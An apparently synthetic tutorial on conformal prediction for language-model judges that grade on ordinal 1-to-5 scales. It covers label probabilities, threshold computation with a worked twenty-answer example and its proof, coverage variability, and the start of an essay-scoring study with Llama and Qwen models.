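# Conformal prediction for ordinal grading with language models: prediction sets from label probabilities

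## Grades, label probabilities and prediction sets

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of plausible answers. Over many cases, the set contains the correct answer at a rate the user chooses in advance, such as 90%. The method works with any model, from linear regression to a large language model, and the guarantee holds however bad the model is. It requires a modest number of cases with known answers, and those cases have to resemble the new ones.

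Grading is a natural use for conformal prediction. Schools, companies and AI researchers now use language models to grade many essays, summaries and replies from other language models. Researchers call a language model in this role a judge. It reads an item along with a rubric and returns a grade, often a whole number from 1 to 5.

Suppose a judge reads a pupil's answer on why the seasons change and gives it a 4, while a teacher gives the same answer a 3. The 4 alone doesn't show whether the judge found a 3 almost as likely or very unlikely, so a school can't use it to pick out doubtful cases for a teacher to check. Judges usually err upward, as this one did. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of judges that rate how relevant a passage is to a search, found labels above the human one far more often than labels below it, for every model and dataset it compared. Most of the errors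 on graded scales were small. Irrelevant passages often got a middling label but rarely the top one.

### An ordered scale with unknown gaps

The grades 1 to 5 form an ordinal scale, meaning the labels have an order but no fixed distance between neighbours. In a rubric where 2 means "wrong, with some relevant material" and 3 means "essentially right", the step from 2 to 3 probably isn't equal to the step from 3 to 4. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) contrasts ordinal ratings with nominal ones, whose categories have no order, like the options A to D in a quiz. All wrong answers on a nominal scale are equally wrong, but on an ordinal scale a 5 in place of a 1 is a much worse error than a 4 in place of a 3.

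Human grades are themselves somewhat unreliable. Lyu and colleagues point to SummEval, a standard collection of human-graded summaries, where the expert graders' first-round agreement was only 0.413 on Krippendorff's alpha. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Any guarantee about prediction sets containing the human grade therefore concerns the grades that particular people gave under a particular rubric.

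### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short chunks of characters: a common word, a piece of a rare one, a digit. At each step it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. For a judge on a five-point scale, the logits of interest belong to the tokens "1" to "5" at the place in the output where the grade goes, and one can apply softmax to those five alone:

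p(k) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + e^(z_3) + e^(z_4) + e^(z_5))

Here z_k is the logit of the token for grade k, and p(k) is that grade's label probability. Lyu and colleagues obtain their judges' grades this way, with no free text. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, have the judge write its reasoning first, then find the rating in the response and take the log probabilities there. They combine tokens that mean the same thing, such as "2" and "two".

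For the answer about the seasons, the numbers might look like this:

| Grade | Logit | e^logit | Label probability | Label probability with logits halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0005 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.004 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 5 | 148.4 | 0.073 | 0.185 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 1,808.0 | 0.895 | 0.646 |
| 5 | 4 | 54.6 | 0.027 | 0.112 |

The judge returns 4, the grade with the highest probability. The teacher's 3 comes second with about 7%.

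Restricting the softmax to five tokens discards the total probability the model gave them. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) separates the total probability on the tokens "1" to "5", out of the whole vocabulary, from the share of that total on the most likely of them. One family of video models in that study put almost no probability on any valid grade. If the five tokens in the table held only 2% of the full distribution, the 4 would have a probability of about 0.018, but the five-way softmax would still show 0.895.

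### Why 0.9 need not mean 90%

A label probability of 0.9 does not guarantee that the teacher will agree nine times in ten. The softmax only converts the model's scores for the five grades into positive numbers that sum to 1, and nothing in that step ties them to a teacher's grades. A judge could put 0.9 on its top grade for every item and match the teacher only half the time. For this reason, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, treat softmax outputs as heuristic estimates of how likely each label is, with no guarantee of accuracy.

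One can check a model's probabilities by collecting items with known answers, sorting them into bins by probability, and comparing the average probability in each bin with how often the answer was right. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) did this for 490 pairs of responses, where the judge had to pick the better of A and B. In the lowest bin, the token probabilities for A averaged 0.03, yet A won 31% of the time. The mean gap across all bins was 0.27, and it fell to 0.12 when the judge wrote out a probability as text instead. These averages weight every bin equally, however few pairs it holds, so 0.27 is a rough figure. Still, most of the token probabilities lay below 0.2 or above 0.8, and the gap in the lowest bin was at least as large as the average.

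Other models are better calibrated, at least on average. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, tested the open model LLaMA-13B on exam questions in 16 subjects. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between probability and accuracy, ranged from 1% to 7% across subjects. For most subjects, though, the largest gap at any one confidence level was substantial. A user who sees a probability of 0.9 therefore can't tell whether it falls in a range where the model's probabilities match its accuracy.

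### Two kinds of calibration

The usual word for the missing property is calibration, and the word causes trouble, since conformal prediction uses it for something else.

Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies. For example, among all items whose top grade has probability 0.9, the human grade should agree on 90%. Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate probabilities, divides every logit by the same constant, which is fitted on labelled data. The last column of the table shows the effect of dividing by 2. The probability of grade 4 drops from 0.895 to 0.646, and that of grade 3 rises from 0.073 to 0.185. The ranking of the grades stays the same, so the judge still returns 4 and disagrees with the teacher.

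Conformal calibration uses the model's probabilities without changing them. It takes a calibration set of held-out items with human grades and looks up the probability the model gave to the human grade on each one. These probabilities determine a single threshold, the lowest probability a grade can have and still be included in the prediction set. The method still works when the model's probabilities are bad. If the model often gives the human grade only 5%, the threshold will be low enough to include grades at 5%. A short proof, which assumes only that the calibration items and the new item are interchangeable, guarantees a minimum rate at which prediction sets contain the human grade.

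*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) uses "calibration" in another sense, for a mapping from a judge's grades to human grades. The mapping is learned from a small sample of paired grades, so a generous judge's 4 might become a 3. This corrects systematic bias, but it still gives one grade per item and doesn't indicate how often that grade is right.

### What a prediction set adds

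Suppose the calibration set leads to the rule "admit every grade with a label probability of at least 0.05". For the answer about the seasons, the prediction set is {3, 4}, which contains the teacher's grade. For a rambling answer whose label probabilities, from 1 to 5, are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15, the same rule admits all five grades. This set doesn't narrow down the grade, but its size is a useful sign that a person should read the answer.

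The size of a prediction set can signal how uncertain the model is. A set of one grade means that the model's probabilities, calibrated against its past record, leave a single candidate, while a set of all five means they rule nothing out. Angelopoulos and Bates observe that sets grow when the model is uncertain or the input is hard, but that their size is only as informative as the nonconformity score, which measures how badly a label fits an item. If the score is random noise, the coverage guarantee still holds, but the sets are random collections of labels.

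*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) builds prediction sets from the judge's grade alone, including every grade within a fixed distance of it, and treats the set's width as a measure of uncertainty from 1 (most confident) to 5 (full uncertainty). With a distance of 1, a judge's 3 always yields {2, 3, 4} and a judge's 5 always yields {4, 5}, so the width depends only on where the grade falls on the scale. Label probabilities differ between items even when the top grade is the same, so sets built from them can distinguish items the judge confidently grades 4 from those where it is unsure.

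### What coverage promises

Coverage is the rate at which prediction sets contain the human grade. The user picks an error rate α, and at α = 0.1 the set is guaranteed to contain the human grade with a probability of at least 90%. A judge could meet this guarantee by always returning all five grades, so reports of coverage should include the average set size.

The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over items and over which items happened to end up in the calibration set. Suppose teachers gave 900 of 1,000 essays a grade of 3 or more and the other 100 a grade of 1 or 2. If the prediction sets contain the human grade for 855 of the better essays and 45 of the weaker ones, overall coverage is exactly 90%, but it is 95% for the better essays and only 45% for the weaker ones. Coverage within a group like this is called conditional coverage, and the basic method does not guarantee it.

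The guarantee also requires the calibration items and the new items to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. If the calibration set contains essays on one topic, graded by one team, the guarantee does not extend to essays on a different topic next year.

### Measuring agreement

Coverage and set size describe the set. To describe the judge's single grade, researchers mostly use three older measures.

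Accuracy is the share of items where the model's grade equals the human grade. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two, in grades. Quadratic-weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared distance to the average squared distance expected if the model's grades were paired with the human grades at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than random pairing. *Beyond the Score* (Karim, Wang and Yuan, 2025) uses it for essays because it penalizes large discrepancies more than near misses.

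An example with five answers shows how accuracy, mean absolute error and quadratic weighted kappa differ. Suppose the human grades are 3, 4, 2, 5, 1 and the model's are 4, 4, 2, 5, 3. Accuracy is 3 out of 5, or 0.6. The distances are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 2, so the mean absolute error is also 0.6. The mean squared distance is 1, and random pairing would give 3.4, so the kappa is 1 − 1/3.4, about 0.71. If the model's last grade were 2 instead of 3, accuracy would stay at 0.6 because the grade would still be wrong, but the mean absolute error would fall to 0.4 and the kappa would rise to 0.89.

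Accuracy ignores the order of the grades. Mean absolute error treats every step as equal, and kappa treats a two-step error as four times as bad as a one-step error, but an ordinal scale supports neither assumption. Subasic and colleagues point out that a method can also keep mean absolute error low by pulling every grade toward the average, which loses the spread of the human grades. When nearly all items deserve the same grade, randomly pairing the grades already gives high agreement, so a judge with decent accuracy can have a poor kappa.

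### Origins

Conformal prediction began at Royal Holloway, University of London. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik (1998), in *Learning by Transduction*, attached a degree of confidence to each prediction of a support-vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, and tested the idea on telling handwritten 2s from 7s. Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders gave the method its modern form the following year, but it still had to repeat the whole computation for every new case. Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues (2002), in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*, avoided most of that repetition by splitting the data once, into a part for training the model and a part for calibration. This split version suits language models because retraining one for each essay would be impractical. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" on 1 December 2003,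 while writing a book on the subject with Vovk. Researchers in language processing began using the method around 2020 with smaller models such as BERT, according to the survey by Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*. Uses with large language models followed in 2023, including Kumar and colleagues' work on exam questions and a system by Allen Ren and colleagues in which a robot asks for help whenever its prediction set contains more than one possible next action. In 2025, Sheng and colleagues applied the method to judges that rate on a scale, and Karim and colleagues applied it to essays.

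## Twenty graded answers: setting the threshold and proving the guarantee

Take a made-up example, with numbers small enough to check by hand. A teacher has graded twenty pupils' answers from 1 to 5. A judge has read the same answers and returned five label probabilities for each. These twenty answers are the calibration set. Split conformal prediction needs one number from each of them, the label probability the judge gave to the teacher's grade. From highest to lowest, the numbers are:

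0.91, 0.89, 0.85, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66, 0.62, 0.58, 0.55, 0.49, 0.44, 0.41, 0.36, 0.31, 0.26, 0.20, 0.12, 0.06

On the first answer the judge and the teacher agree. On the last, the judge put 94% on grades the teacher did not give.

### From twenty numbers to one threshold

The school picks an error rate of α = 0.1. The procedure has the same four steps that Angelopoulos and Bates give for labelling photographs.

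1. Subtract each of the twenty probabilities from 1 to get a nonconformity score. The 0.91 becomes 0.09 and the 0.06 becomes 0.94, so a high score marks a human grade that fits badly according to the judge.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The last three are 0.80, 0.88 and 0.94.
3. Take the k-th smallest score as the threshold q̂, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here n is the number of calibration answers and the brackets mean rounding up. Since 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, k is 19 and q̂ is 0.88.
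4. For a new answer, compute 1 − p for every grade and keep the grades whose score is at most 0.88. That is the same as keeping every grade with a label probability of at least 0.12.

The fourth step works without the teacher's grade, which nobody has for a new answer. Here are two new answers:

| Grade | Label probability, first answer | Label probability, second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
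| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

For the first answer, grades 3 and 4 meet the 0.12 threshold, so the prediction set is {3, 4}. For the second, the set is {1, 4, 5}, which skips grades 2 and 3. That gap is odd on an ordered scale, but none of the four steps uses the order of the grades.

For the answer about the seasons, the judge gave probability 0.895 to grade 4 and 0.073 to grade 3, the teacher's grade. The prediction set is now {4}, which misses the teacher's grade because the judge was confident in the wrong one.

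The school must choose the judge, its prompt and the score before it looks at the calibration answers. Suppose it tries two judges on the twenty answers and keeps the one that makes smaller errors. That judge did well on these answers partly by luck, so the threshold comes out too strict and the guarantee no longer holds. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024), a textbook on the proofs behind the method, includes a version of this mistake as an exercise. The school can avoid it by choosing between judges on one batch of graded answers and calibrating on another.

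### Why the 19th score and not the 18th

The 18th score is too low a threshold for 90% coverage, even though eighteen is 90% of twenty. It is 0.80, which keeps grades with a probability of at least 0.20. The first new answer still gets {3, 4}, but the second loses grade 1 and gets {4, 5}. Sets built with this threshold contain the teacher's grade at a rate of 18/21, or 85.7%, for the reason given in the proof below.

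The school fitted the threshold to these twenty answers, but the new answer is a twenty-first. To be safe, we count the new answer as a miss. With m misses among the calibration answers, the error rate over all twenty-one is (m + 1)/21, and keeping it at or below 0.1 allows only one calibration miss. The 19th score meets this limit because exactly one calibration answer scores above it. Angelopoulos and colleagues write the same correction as a stricter limit on the calibration error rate, α − (1 − α)/n, which here is 0.055 instead of 0.1.

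The correction has less effect as the calibration set grows. With twenty answers, it raises the guaranteed coverage by nearly five percentage points. With a thousand, it raises it only from 900/1001, or 89.9%, to 901/1001, or 90.01%.

Software can also err in the other direction and set the threshold too high. The one-line Python version that Angelopoulos and Bates print uses numpy to compute the 19/20 quantile, rounding up between neighbouring values. On twenty scores numpy returns the 20th, 0.94, because it measures positions in nineteen steps from the first value to the last, and 95% of the way along falls just past the 19th value. The resulting sets are too large, since they include any grade with a probability of 0.06 or more. They still meet the coverage guarantee, and with a thousand answers the difference would be negligible, but with twenty it is better to sort the scores and take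 the 19th.

### The proof

The new answer's human grade has a nonconformity score, even if the teacher hasn't assigned the grade yet. The prediction set contains the human grade exactly when this score is at most q̂. So the set's coverage is the probability that the new score is at most the 19th smallest of the twenty calibration scores.

We sort the new score together with the other twenty, assuming for now that no two are equal. If the twenty-one answers are exchangeable, every ordering of their scores is equally likely, so the new score has probability 1/21 of taking any given place.

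If the new score is among the 19 smallest of the 21 scores, at most 18 calibration scores lie below it, so it is below the 19th smallest calibration score and the set contains the human grade. If it is one of the two largest, at least 19 calibration scores lie below it and the set excludes the human grade. Coverage is therefore 19/21, or 90.5%. Using the 18th smallest calibration score as the threshold would give 18/21.

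For any n and α, the argument gives

coverage = k/(n + 1), with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

Rounding up makes k at least (n + 1)(1 − α), so coverage is at least 1 − α. It adds less than 1, so coverage is less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The lower bound here is 90%, and the upper bound is 94.8% for twenty answers and 90.1% for a thousand.

The lower bound goes back to Vovk and his co-workers. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) added the upper bound in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*. Their bound has 2/(n + 2) instead of the 1/(n + 1) above because their n is the size of the whole dataset, half of which they use for calibration.

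The proof uses only the ranks of the scores, so coverage holds however poor the judge is. The upper bound limits how far coverage can exceed 90%, but it doesn't limit the size of the sets. A judge with useless probabilities can reach exactly 90.5% coverage while returning sets that contain four of the five grades.

The guarantee, however, depends on exchangeability. If the new answer comes from a harder exam, its score is more likely to take one of the top places, so its probability of taking each of those places is no longer 1/21.

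### Ties

When two answers have the same score, "place 19" is ambiguous, but the lower bound on coverage still holds. Breaking each tie with a coin toss makes every place equally likely again. A label whose score ties with the threshold is in the set however the coin lands, so ties can only add coverage.

The upper bound on coverage can fail when scores tie. In the extreme case, a judge gives each of the five grades a probability of 0.2 on every answer. All scores and the threshold are then 0.8, so every set contains all five grades and coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues correct the bound by adding the probability that the new score ties with any calibration score. They also give, as an exercise, a tighter version that counts only the scores tied at the threshold, since ties elsewhere don't raise coverage.

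Probabilities read off a judge's softmax have many decimals and rarely tie. Probabilities that a judge writes out as text, or that a user estimates by asking for ten grades and counting, come in coarse steps and are more likely to tie. If the twenty probabilities above are rounded to one decimal, 0.12 and 0.06 both become 0.1, so the 19th and 20th scores are both 0.9. Every grade with a probability of at least 0.1 then enters the prediction set, including grade 3 for the second new answer, and all twenty calibration answers fall within the threshold instead of nineteen.

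Adding a tiny random number to every calibration score and every new score breaks the ties and restores the upper bound. But two identical answers can then get different sets, which a school would find hard to explain to parents. Angelopoulos and Bates note that practitioners usually skip the randomization and accept slightly larger sets.

### The same sets from p-values

There is a second way to build the set, which gives a number for each grade instead of a yes or no. Consider one candidate grade for the new answer and suppose, for the sake of argument, that it is the human grade. Its score ought then to look like one more draw from the same source as the twenty calibration scores. The conformal p-value measures how extreme it is among them:

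p-value of a grade = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the new answer itself. For the second new answer the calculation runs as follows.

| Grade | Label probability | Score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 2 | 3/21 = 0.143 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 1/21 = 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 | 2/21 = 0.095 |
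| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 6 | 7/21 = 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 4 | 5/21 = 0.238 |

The prediction set consists of the grades whose p-value is above α. At α = 0.1 that is {1, 4, 5}, the same set as before, and the two sets must always match here. A grade falls outside the earlier set when its score exceeds the 19th smallest calibration score. At most one calibration score can then be as high, so the grade's p-value is at most 2/21, which is below 0.1. For a grade inside the earlier set, at least two calibration scores, the 19th and 20th, are as high, so its p-value is at least 3/21, which is above 0.1.

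Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, defines the method this way. "Inductive" is the older name for the split version. Vovk also uses this definition to explain the term "calibration set", since the set is used to convert raw scores to a probability-type scale.

The same table of p-values gives the prediction set for every α. With α = 0.2 the set shrinks to {4, 5}, and with α = 0.25 to {4}. With α = 0.05 it grows to {1, 3, 4, 5}. For α below 1/21, no p-value is small enough to exclude a grade, so the set contains all five. The p-values are not probabilities that each grade is right. They sum to 0.857 here and have no fixed sum in general.

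### Nine answers at the very least

That last case happens when the calibration set is too small. With eight calibration answers and α = 0.1, k is ⌈9 × 0.9⌉ = 9, but there are only eight scores. The rule then sets the threshold to infinity, so every set contains every grade, which makes coverage 100% but the sets useless.

Eight graded answers are too few, even if the school sets the threshold at the highest of their scores. The new answer's score would exceed that threshold whenever the new answer was the worst-fitting of the nine, which has a probability of 1/9, or 11.1%, above the 10% limit. With nine graded answers the probability is 1/10, so the highest score just suffices. In general, n must be at least 1/α − 1, so 95% coverage requires at least nineteen graded answers and 99% requires at least ninety-nine.

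Nine graded answers are the bare minimum and a poor choice, because the threshold is then the worst of the nine scores and a single careless grade from the teacher can determine it.

### A different twenty answers

The 90.5% is an average over calibration sets as well as new answers, but a school calibrates once and keeps the same threshold. If the twenty answers were unusually easy for the judge, the threshold is too strict and coverage stays below 90% for as long as the school uses it.

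To see how far coverage can fall for a particular calibration set, let F(s) be the share of all future answers whose human grade scores at most s. Coverage with threshold q̂ is then F(q̂). If we replace each calibration score s with F(s), an answer gets 0.3 when 30% of all answers score no higher than it does. As long as scores don't tie, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any judge and rubric. Since q̂ is the 19th smallest of the twenty calibration scores, coverage behaves like the 19th smallest of twenty random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

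Statisticians know the distribution of that quantity. The k-th smallest of n such random numbers follows the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Writing l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋, with the brackets now meaning rounding down, k equals n + 1 − l and coverage follows

Beta(n + 1 − l, l).

Its average is (n + 1 − l)/(n + 1), which is the k/(n + 1) of the proof, and its standard deviation is

√( l (n + 1 − l) / ((n + 1)² (n + 2)) ).

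For twenty answers, l is 2, the distribution is Beta(19, 2) and the standard deviation is 6.3 percentage points. Coverage falls below 80% when at least nineteen of the twenty random numbers fall below 0.8, which has probability 0.8²⁰ + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹, or 6.9%. The same calculation with 0.9 in place of 0.8 shows that about 39% of schools that calibrate on twenty answers get true coverage below the 90% they asked for. Higher coverage at the other schools keeps the average at or above 90%.

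| Calibration answers | Score used as threshold | Average coverage | Standard deviation of true coverage | Standard deviation measured on 100 test answers | Standard deviation measured on 1,000 test answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19th | 90.5% | 6.3 points | 6.9 points | 6.3 points |
| 100 | 91st | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 4.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 901st | 90.0% | 0.9 points | 3.1 points | 1.3 points |

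The spread in coverage shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes about four times as many graded answers. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend around 1,000, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92%. A thousand hand-graded answers to one question is a lot for a school, and a hundred may be a fair compromise if the school can tolerate a true coverage of 85% occasionally.

A user who can't tolerate that can ask for at least 90% coverage from, say, nine calibration sets in ten, instead of 90% on average over calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues achieve this by running the same procedure at a stricter error rate, which they calculate from the Beta distribution. With a hundred answers, the threshold becomes the 95th score instead of the 91st. With twenty answers, even the highest score isn't enough, because all twenty random numbers fall below 0.9 with probability 0.9²⁰,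 or 12%, which is above the 10% allowed. This guarantee requires at least 22 answers.

Vovk's formula for the stricter rate, α − √(−ln δ / (2n)), needs no Beta tables. Here n is the number of graded answers and δ is the accepted share of bad calibration sets. The formula is cruder than the Beta calculation, and with α and δ both at 0.1 it works only when n is above 115.

This stronger guarantee, like the Beta distribution, requires the answers to be independent draws from one source, not just exchangeable. Exchangeable answers can share an influence, such as a teacher who was strict all week, and then a larger calibration set from that week may not bring coverage closer to 90%. When scores tie, the Beta distribution gives a lower bound on coverage.

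### Checking coverage on test answers

A school can test its sets on further answers that a teacher has graded, counting how often the set contains the grade. That count is noisy. Even if the true coverage for this calibration set is 90%, a hundred test answers will often show 87% or 93%. The count is binomial, and its underlying probability follows a Beta distribution across calibration sets, so overall the count has a beta-binomial distribution. Angelopoulos and Bates give the standard deviation of the measured rate. Its variance is the variance of the true coverage multiplied by 1 + (n + 1)/n_test, where n is the number of calibration answers and n_test is the number of test answers.

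The last two columns of the table come from this formula. With 1,000 calibration answers and only 100 test answers, nearly all the fluctuation in measured coverage comes from the choice of test answers. If a school calibrates on 100 answers, tests on another 100 and finds 84% coverage, its result is about one and a half standard deviations below the average. That is no evidence of a mistake in the code or a change in the pupils, but 70% coverage would be.

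*Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), which applies the method to fast approximations of slow simulations, treats test noise as negligible once there are about a million test cases. The factor above suggests that most users need fewer, since a test set ten times the size of the calibration set adds only about 5% to the standard deviation.

To get a steadier estimate of coverage, researchers often pool their graded answers, split them at random into calibration and test halves, and repeat the split a hundred times or more. The average coverage should then be close to 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend this as a check on the implementation and give the expected standard deviation of the average over R repetitions, which falls with the square root of R. Their formula assumes the repetitions are independent, but random splits of the same few hundred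 answers share most of their data. A hundred splits therefore provide less information than a hundred fresh datasets. An average coverage of 90.2% suggests that the code is right, but it doesn't show what coverage a single school will get.

### Why nobody can promise 90% for each answer

With a larger calibration set, coverage depends less on which answers were sampled for it, but the guarantee is still an average over answers. It does not mean that a particular pupil's set has a 90% chance of containing the teacher's grade.

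Vovk proved a version of an earlier result by Lei and Wasserman that rules out a useful 90% guarantee for every single answer if the guarantee must hold for any source of data. A method with such a guarantee must include each label at least 90% of the time on any input that has no chance of turning up twice. With five grades, the average set for such inputs then has at least 4.5 of them. Returning all five grades 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise would give the same guarantee with an average of 4.5 grades, without reading the answers.

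To sketch the proof, fix a new answer and any grade, say 2. The calibration data contain no copy of this answer, so they are consistent with a distribution in which this exact text always gets a 2. A method that guarantees 90% coverage for each answer under every distribution must include 2 in this answer's set at least 90% of the time under that one. The calibration data don't distinguish that distribution from the real one, so the method must include 2 about as often under the real one. The same argument applies to every other grade.

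Essays nearly meet the theorem's condition, since hardly any two are identical. The theorem still allows weaker guarantees, such as coverage within each of a few large groups, which a method can achieve by calibrating on each group separately. If the judge's probabilities are nearly right, coverage can also be close to 90% for most answers, though this isn't guaranteed.

### Scores that change nothing and scores that do

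Some papers use −log p as the nonconformity score instead of 1 − p, which gives the same prediction sets. Both scores rise as p falls, so they sort the calibration answers in the same order, and the same answer is 19th. Its probability is 0.12, so the threshold is −ln 0.12, or about 2.12. A grade enters the set when −ln p is at most 2.12, which again means that p is at least 0.12. Any other strictly increasing function of the score also gives the same sets, and Angelopoulos and colleagues use −p.

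Temperature scaling can change the size of the prediction sets, even though it preserves the ranking of the grades within each answer. The threshold depends on the ranking across answers, which can change. Suppose the judge gives one answer a probability of 0.45 on the teacher's grade and 0.55 on another grade. It gives a second answer 0.48 on the teacher's grade and 0.13 on each of the other four. The teacher's grade has the higher probability on the second answer. Halving the logits changes the 0.45 to about 0.47 and the 0.48 to about 0.32, which reverses the order. Coverage still holds, because the proof works for any fixed score.

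*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) identifies the rule with the smallest average set size among all rules whose sets contain the right label at a required rate. The result assumes an ideal case in which the true probability of every grade, given the answer, is known. The rule keeps the labels whose true probability exceeds a threshold t, which is the same for every item. The one-minus-probability score produces exactly this kind of rule.

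Each grade added to an answer's set increases the total size of the sets by one and raises expected coverage in proportion to the probability that the grade is correct. To reach a coverage target with the smallest total size, one therefore adds the most probable grades first, across all answers, and stops when the target is met.

In one example, half the answers are easy, with true probabilities of 0.95 for one grade and 0.05 for its neighbour. The other half are hard, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on four grades. A threshold of 0.3 puts one grade in each easy answer's set and two in each hard answer's set. The average size is 1.5 and coverage is (0.95 + 0.7)/2, or 82.5%. A rule that put two grades in the easy answers' sets and one in the hard answers' sets would have the same average size, but its coverage would be only (1 + 0.4)/2, or 70%.

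The full proof takes a few lines. Call the threshold rule A and let B be any rival whose coverage is at least as high. For each grade in a set, write down its true probability minus t, and add these up over the set. On every answer the total for A is at least as large as for B, because A includes every grade for which the difference is positive and none for which it is negative. Now average over all answers. The probabilities in the sets average out to coverage, and the number of t's subtracted averages out to set size, so

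coverage(A) − t × size(A) ≥ coverage(B) − t × size(B).

Since coverage(B) is at least coverage(A), size(B) must be at least size(A). Sadinle and colleagues identify this as a case of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about the most powerful statistical test. They also require that the true probabilities not pile up at exactly t, because otherwise the rule may not be able to hit the target rate.

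A real judge's label probabilities are estimates, sometimes poor ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the conformal sets approach the smallest possible average size if the estimates approach the true probabilities as the data grow. Calibrating a finished language model on more answers changes the threshold but not the probabilities, so a particular judge's sets need not approach that minimum. The theorem is a good reason to try the one-minus-probability score first, but another score, or a judge with recalibrated probabilities, might still give smaller sets at the same coverage.

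Minimizing the average set size also makes coverage uneven. In the example, coverage is 95% for the easy answers and 70% for the hard ones, because the method leaves out grades where they add little coverage, which is on the hard answers.

### When the set comes out empty

Raising the error rate far enough leaves some answers with no grade at all. If the school in the example raises it to α = 0.3, then k is ⌈14.7⌉ = 15, the threshold score is 0.64, and a grade needs a probability of at least 0.36 to be included. The rambling answer from before, with probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15, has no such grade, so its prediction set is empty and necessarily misses the correct grade. Some of the 30% of errors that the rule permits therefore fall on answers that would need the largest sets to cover the correct grade.

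The most probable of five grades always has a probability of at least 0.2. Sets can therefore be empty only if the probability threshold is above 0.2, and none will be empty at 0.12. Sadinle and colleagues attribute empty sets to a high allowed error rate or to labels that are easy to tell apart. A strong judge can therefore produce empty sets even at α = 0.1. If it gives at least 0.6 to the teacher's grade on nineteen of the twenty answers, the threshold can reach 0.6, and any answer where the judge splits its probability about evenly between two grades gets an empty set. Sadinle and colleagues take empty sets as a hint that the user could choose a higher coverage level. An answer unlike any the judge handles well can also get an empty set, and a teacher would want to see it.

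The quickest fix is to return the most probable grade whenever the set is empty. This never lowers coverage, and it raises the average set size by exactly the share of sets that were empty. But the rambling answer then gets the set {3}, which looks the same as the set for an answer the judge grades with high confidence, so a school that sends only answers with large sets to a teacher would not send this one.

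The alternative is to lower the threshold until no set can be empty, which for five grades means capping it at 0.2. Sadinle and colleagues show that, with a single threshold on true probabilities, this rules out empty sets with the smallest average set size. The rambling answer now gets {2, 3, 4}, and a teacher can see that the judge was unsure. Other answers also get larger sets, because grades with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.36 are now included for every answer. The human grade is now above the threshold for eighteen of the twenty calibration answers, up from fifteen.

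With a hundred labels, the cap would be 0.01 and the sets would be very large. For long label lists, they prefer to give each label its own threshold and lower the thresholds step by step, wherever that adds least to the average set size. In one of their simulated examples with three classes, this removed every empty set, and the average set size was 1.028.

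## Essay scoring with Llama and Qwen: when grades are tokens

Karim and colleagues ran the four steps of the last section on real essays, with the one-minus-probability score and α = 0.1. They used two open models, Meta's Llama-3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 3B, plus the older Llama-2 7B on one of three corpora. They fine-tuned each model on essays that already had human grades. To fit the job on a single graphics card, they stored the weights at low precision (4 bits each) and trained only small add-on matrices (LoRA).

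They used 70% of each corpus for training and divided the rest once into equal calibration and test halves.

| Corpus | Grades | Training essays | Calibration essays | Test essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP Prompt 1 | 2 to 12 | 1,248 | 268 | 267 |
| TOEFL11 | low, medium, high | 8,470 | 1,815 | 1,815 |
| Cambridge-FCE | low, medium, high | 1,742 | 373 | 373 |

ASAP Prompt 1 contains secondary-school students' essays on one question. TOEFL11 and Cambridge-FCE come from exams for learners of English. The Cambridge essays originally had grades from 1 to 40, which Karim and colleagues split into three bands at 18 and 30. These bands are 18, 12 and 10 points wide, although the paper describes them as equal-width thirds.

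| Corpus | Model | Accuracy | Kappa | Coverage | Average set size | UAcc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP Prompt 1 | Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.50 | 0.69 | 91% | 3.51 | 0.88 |
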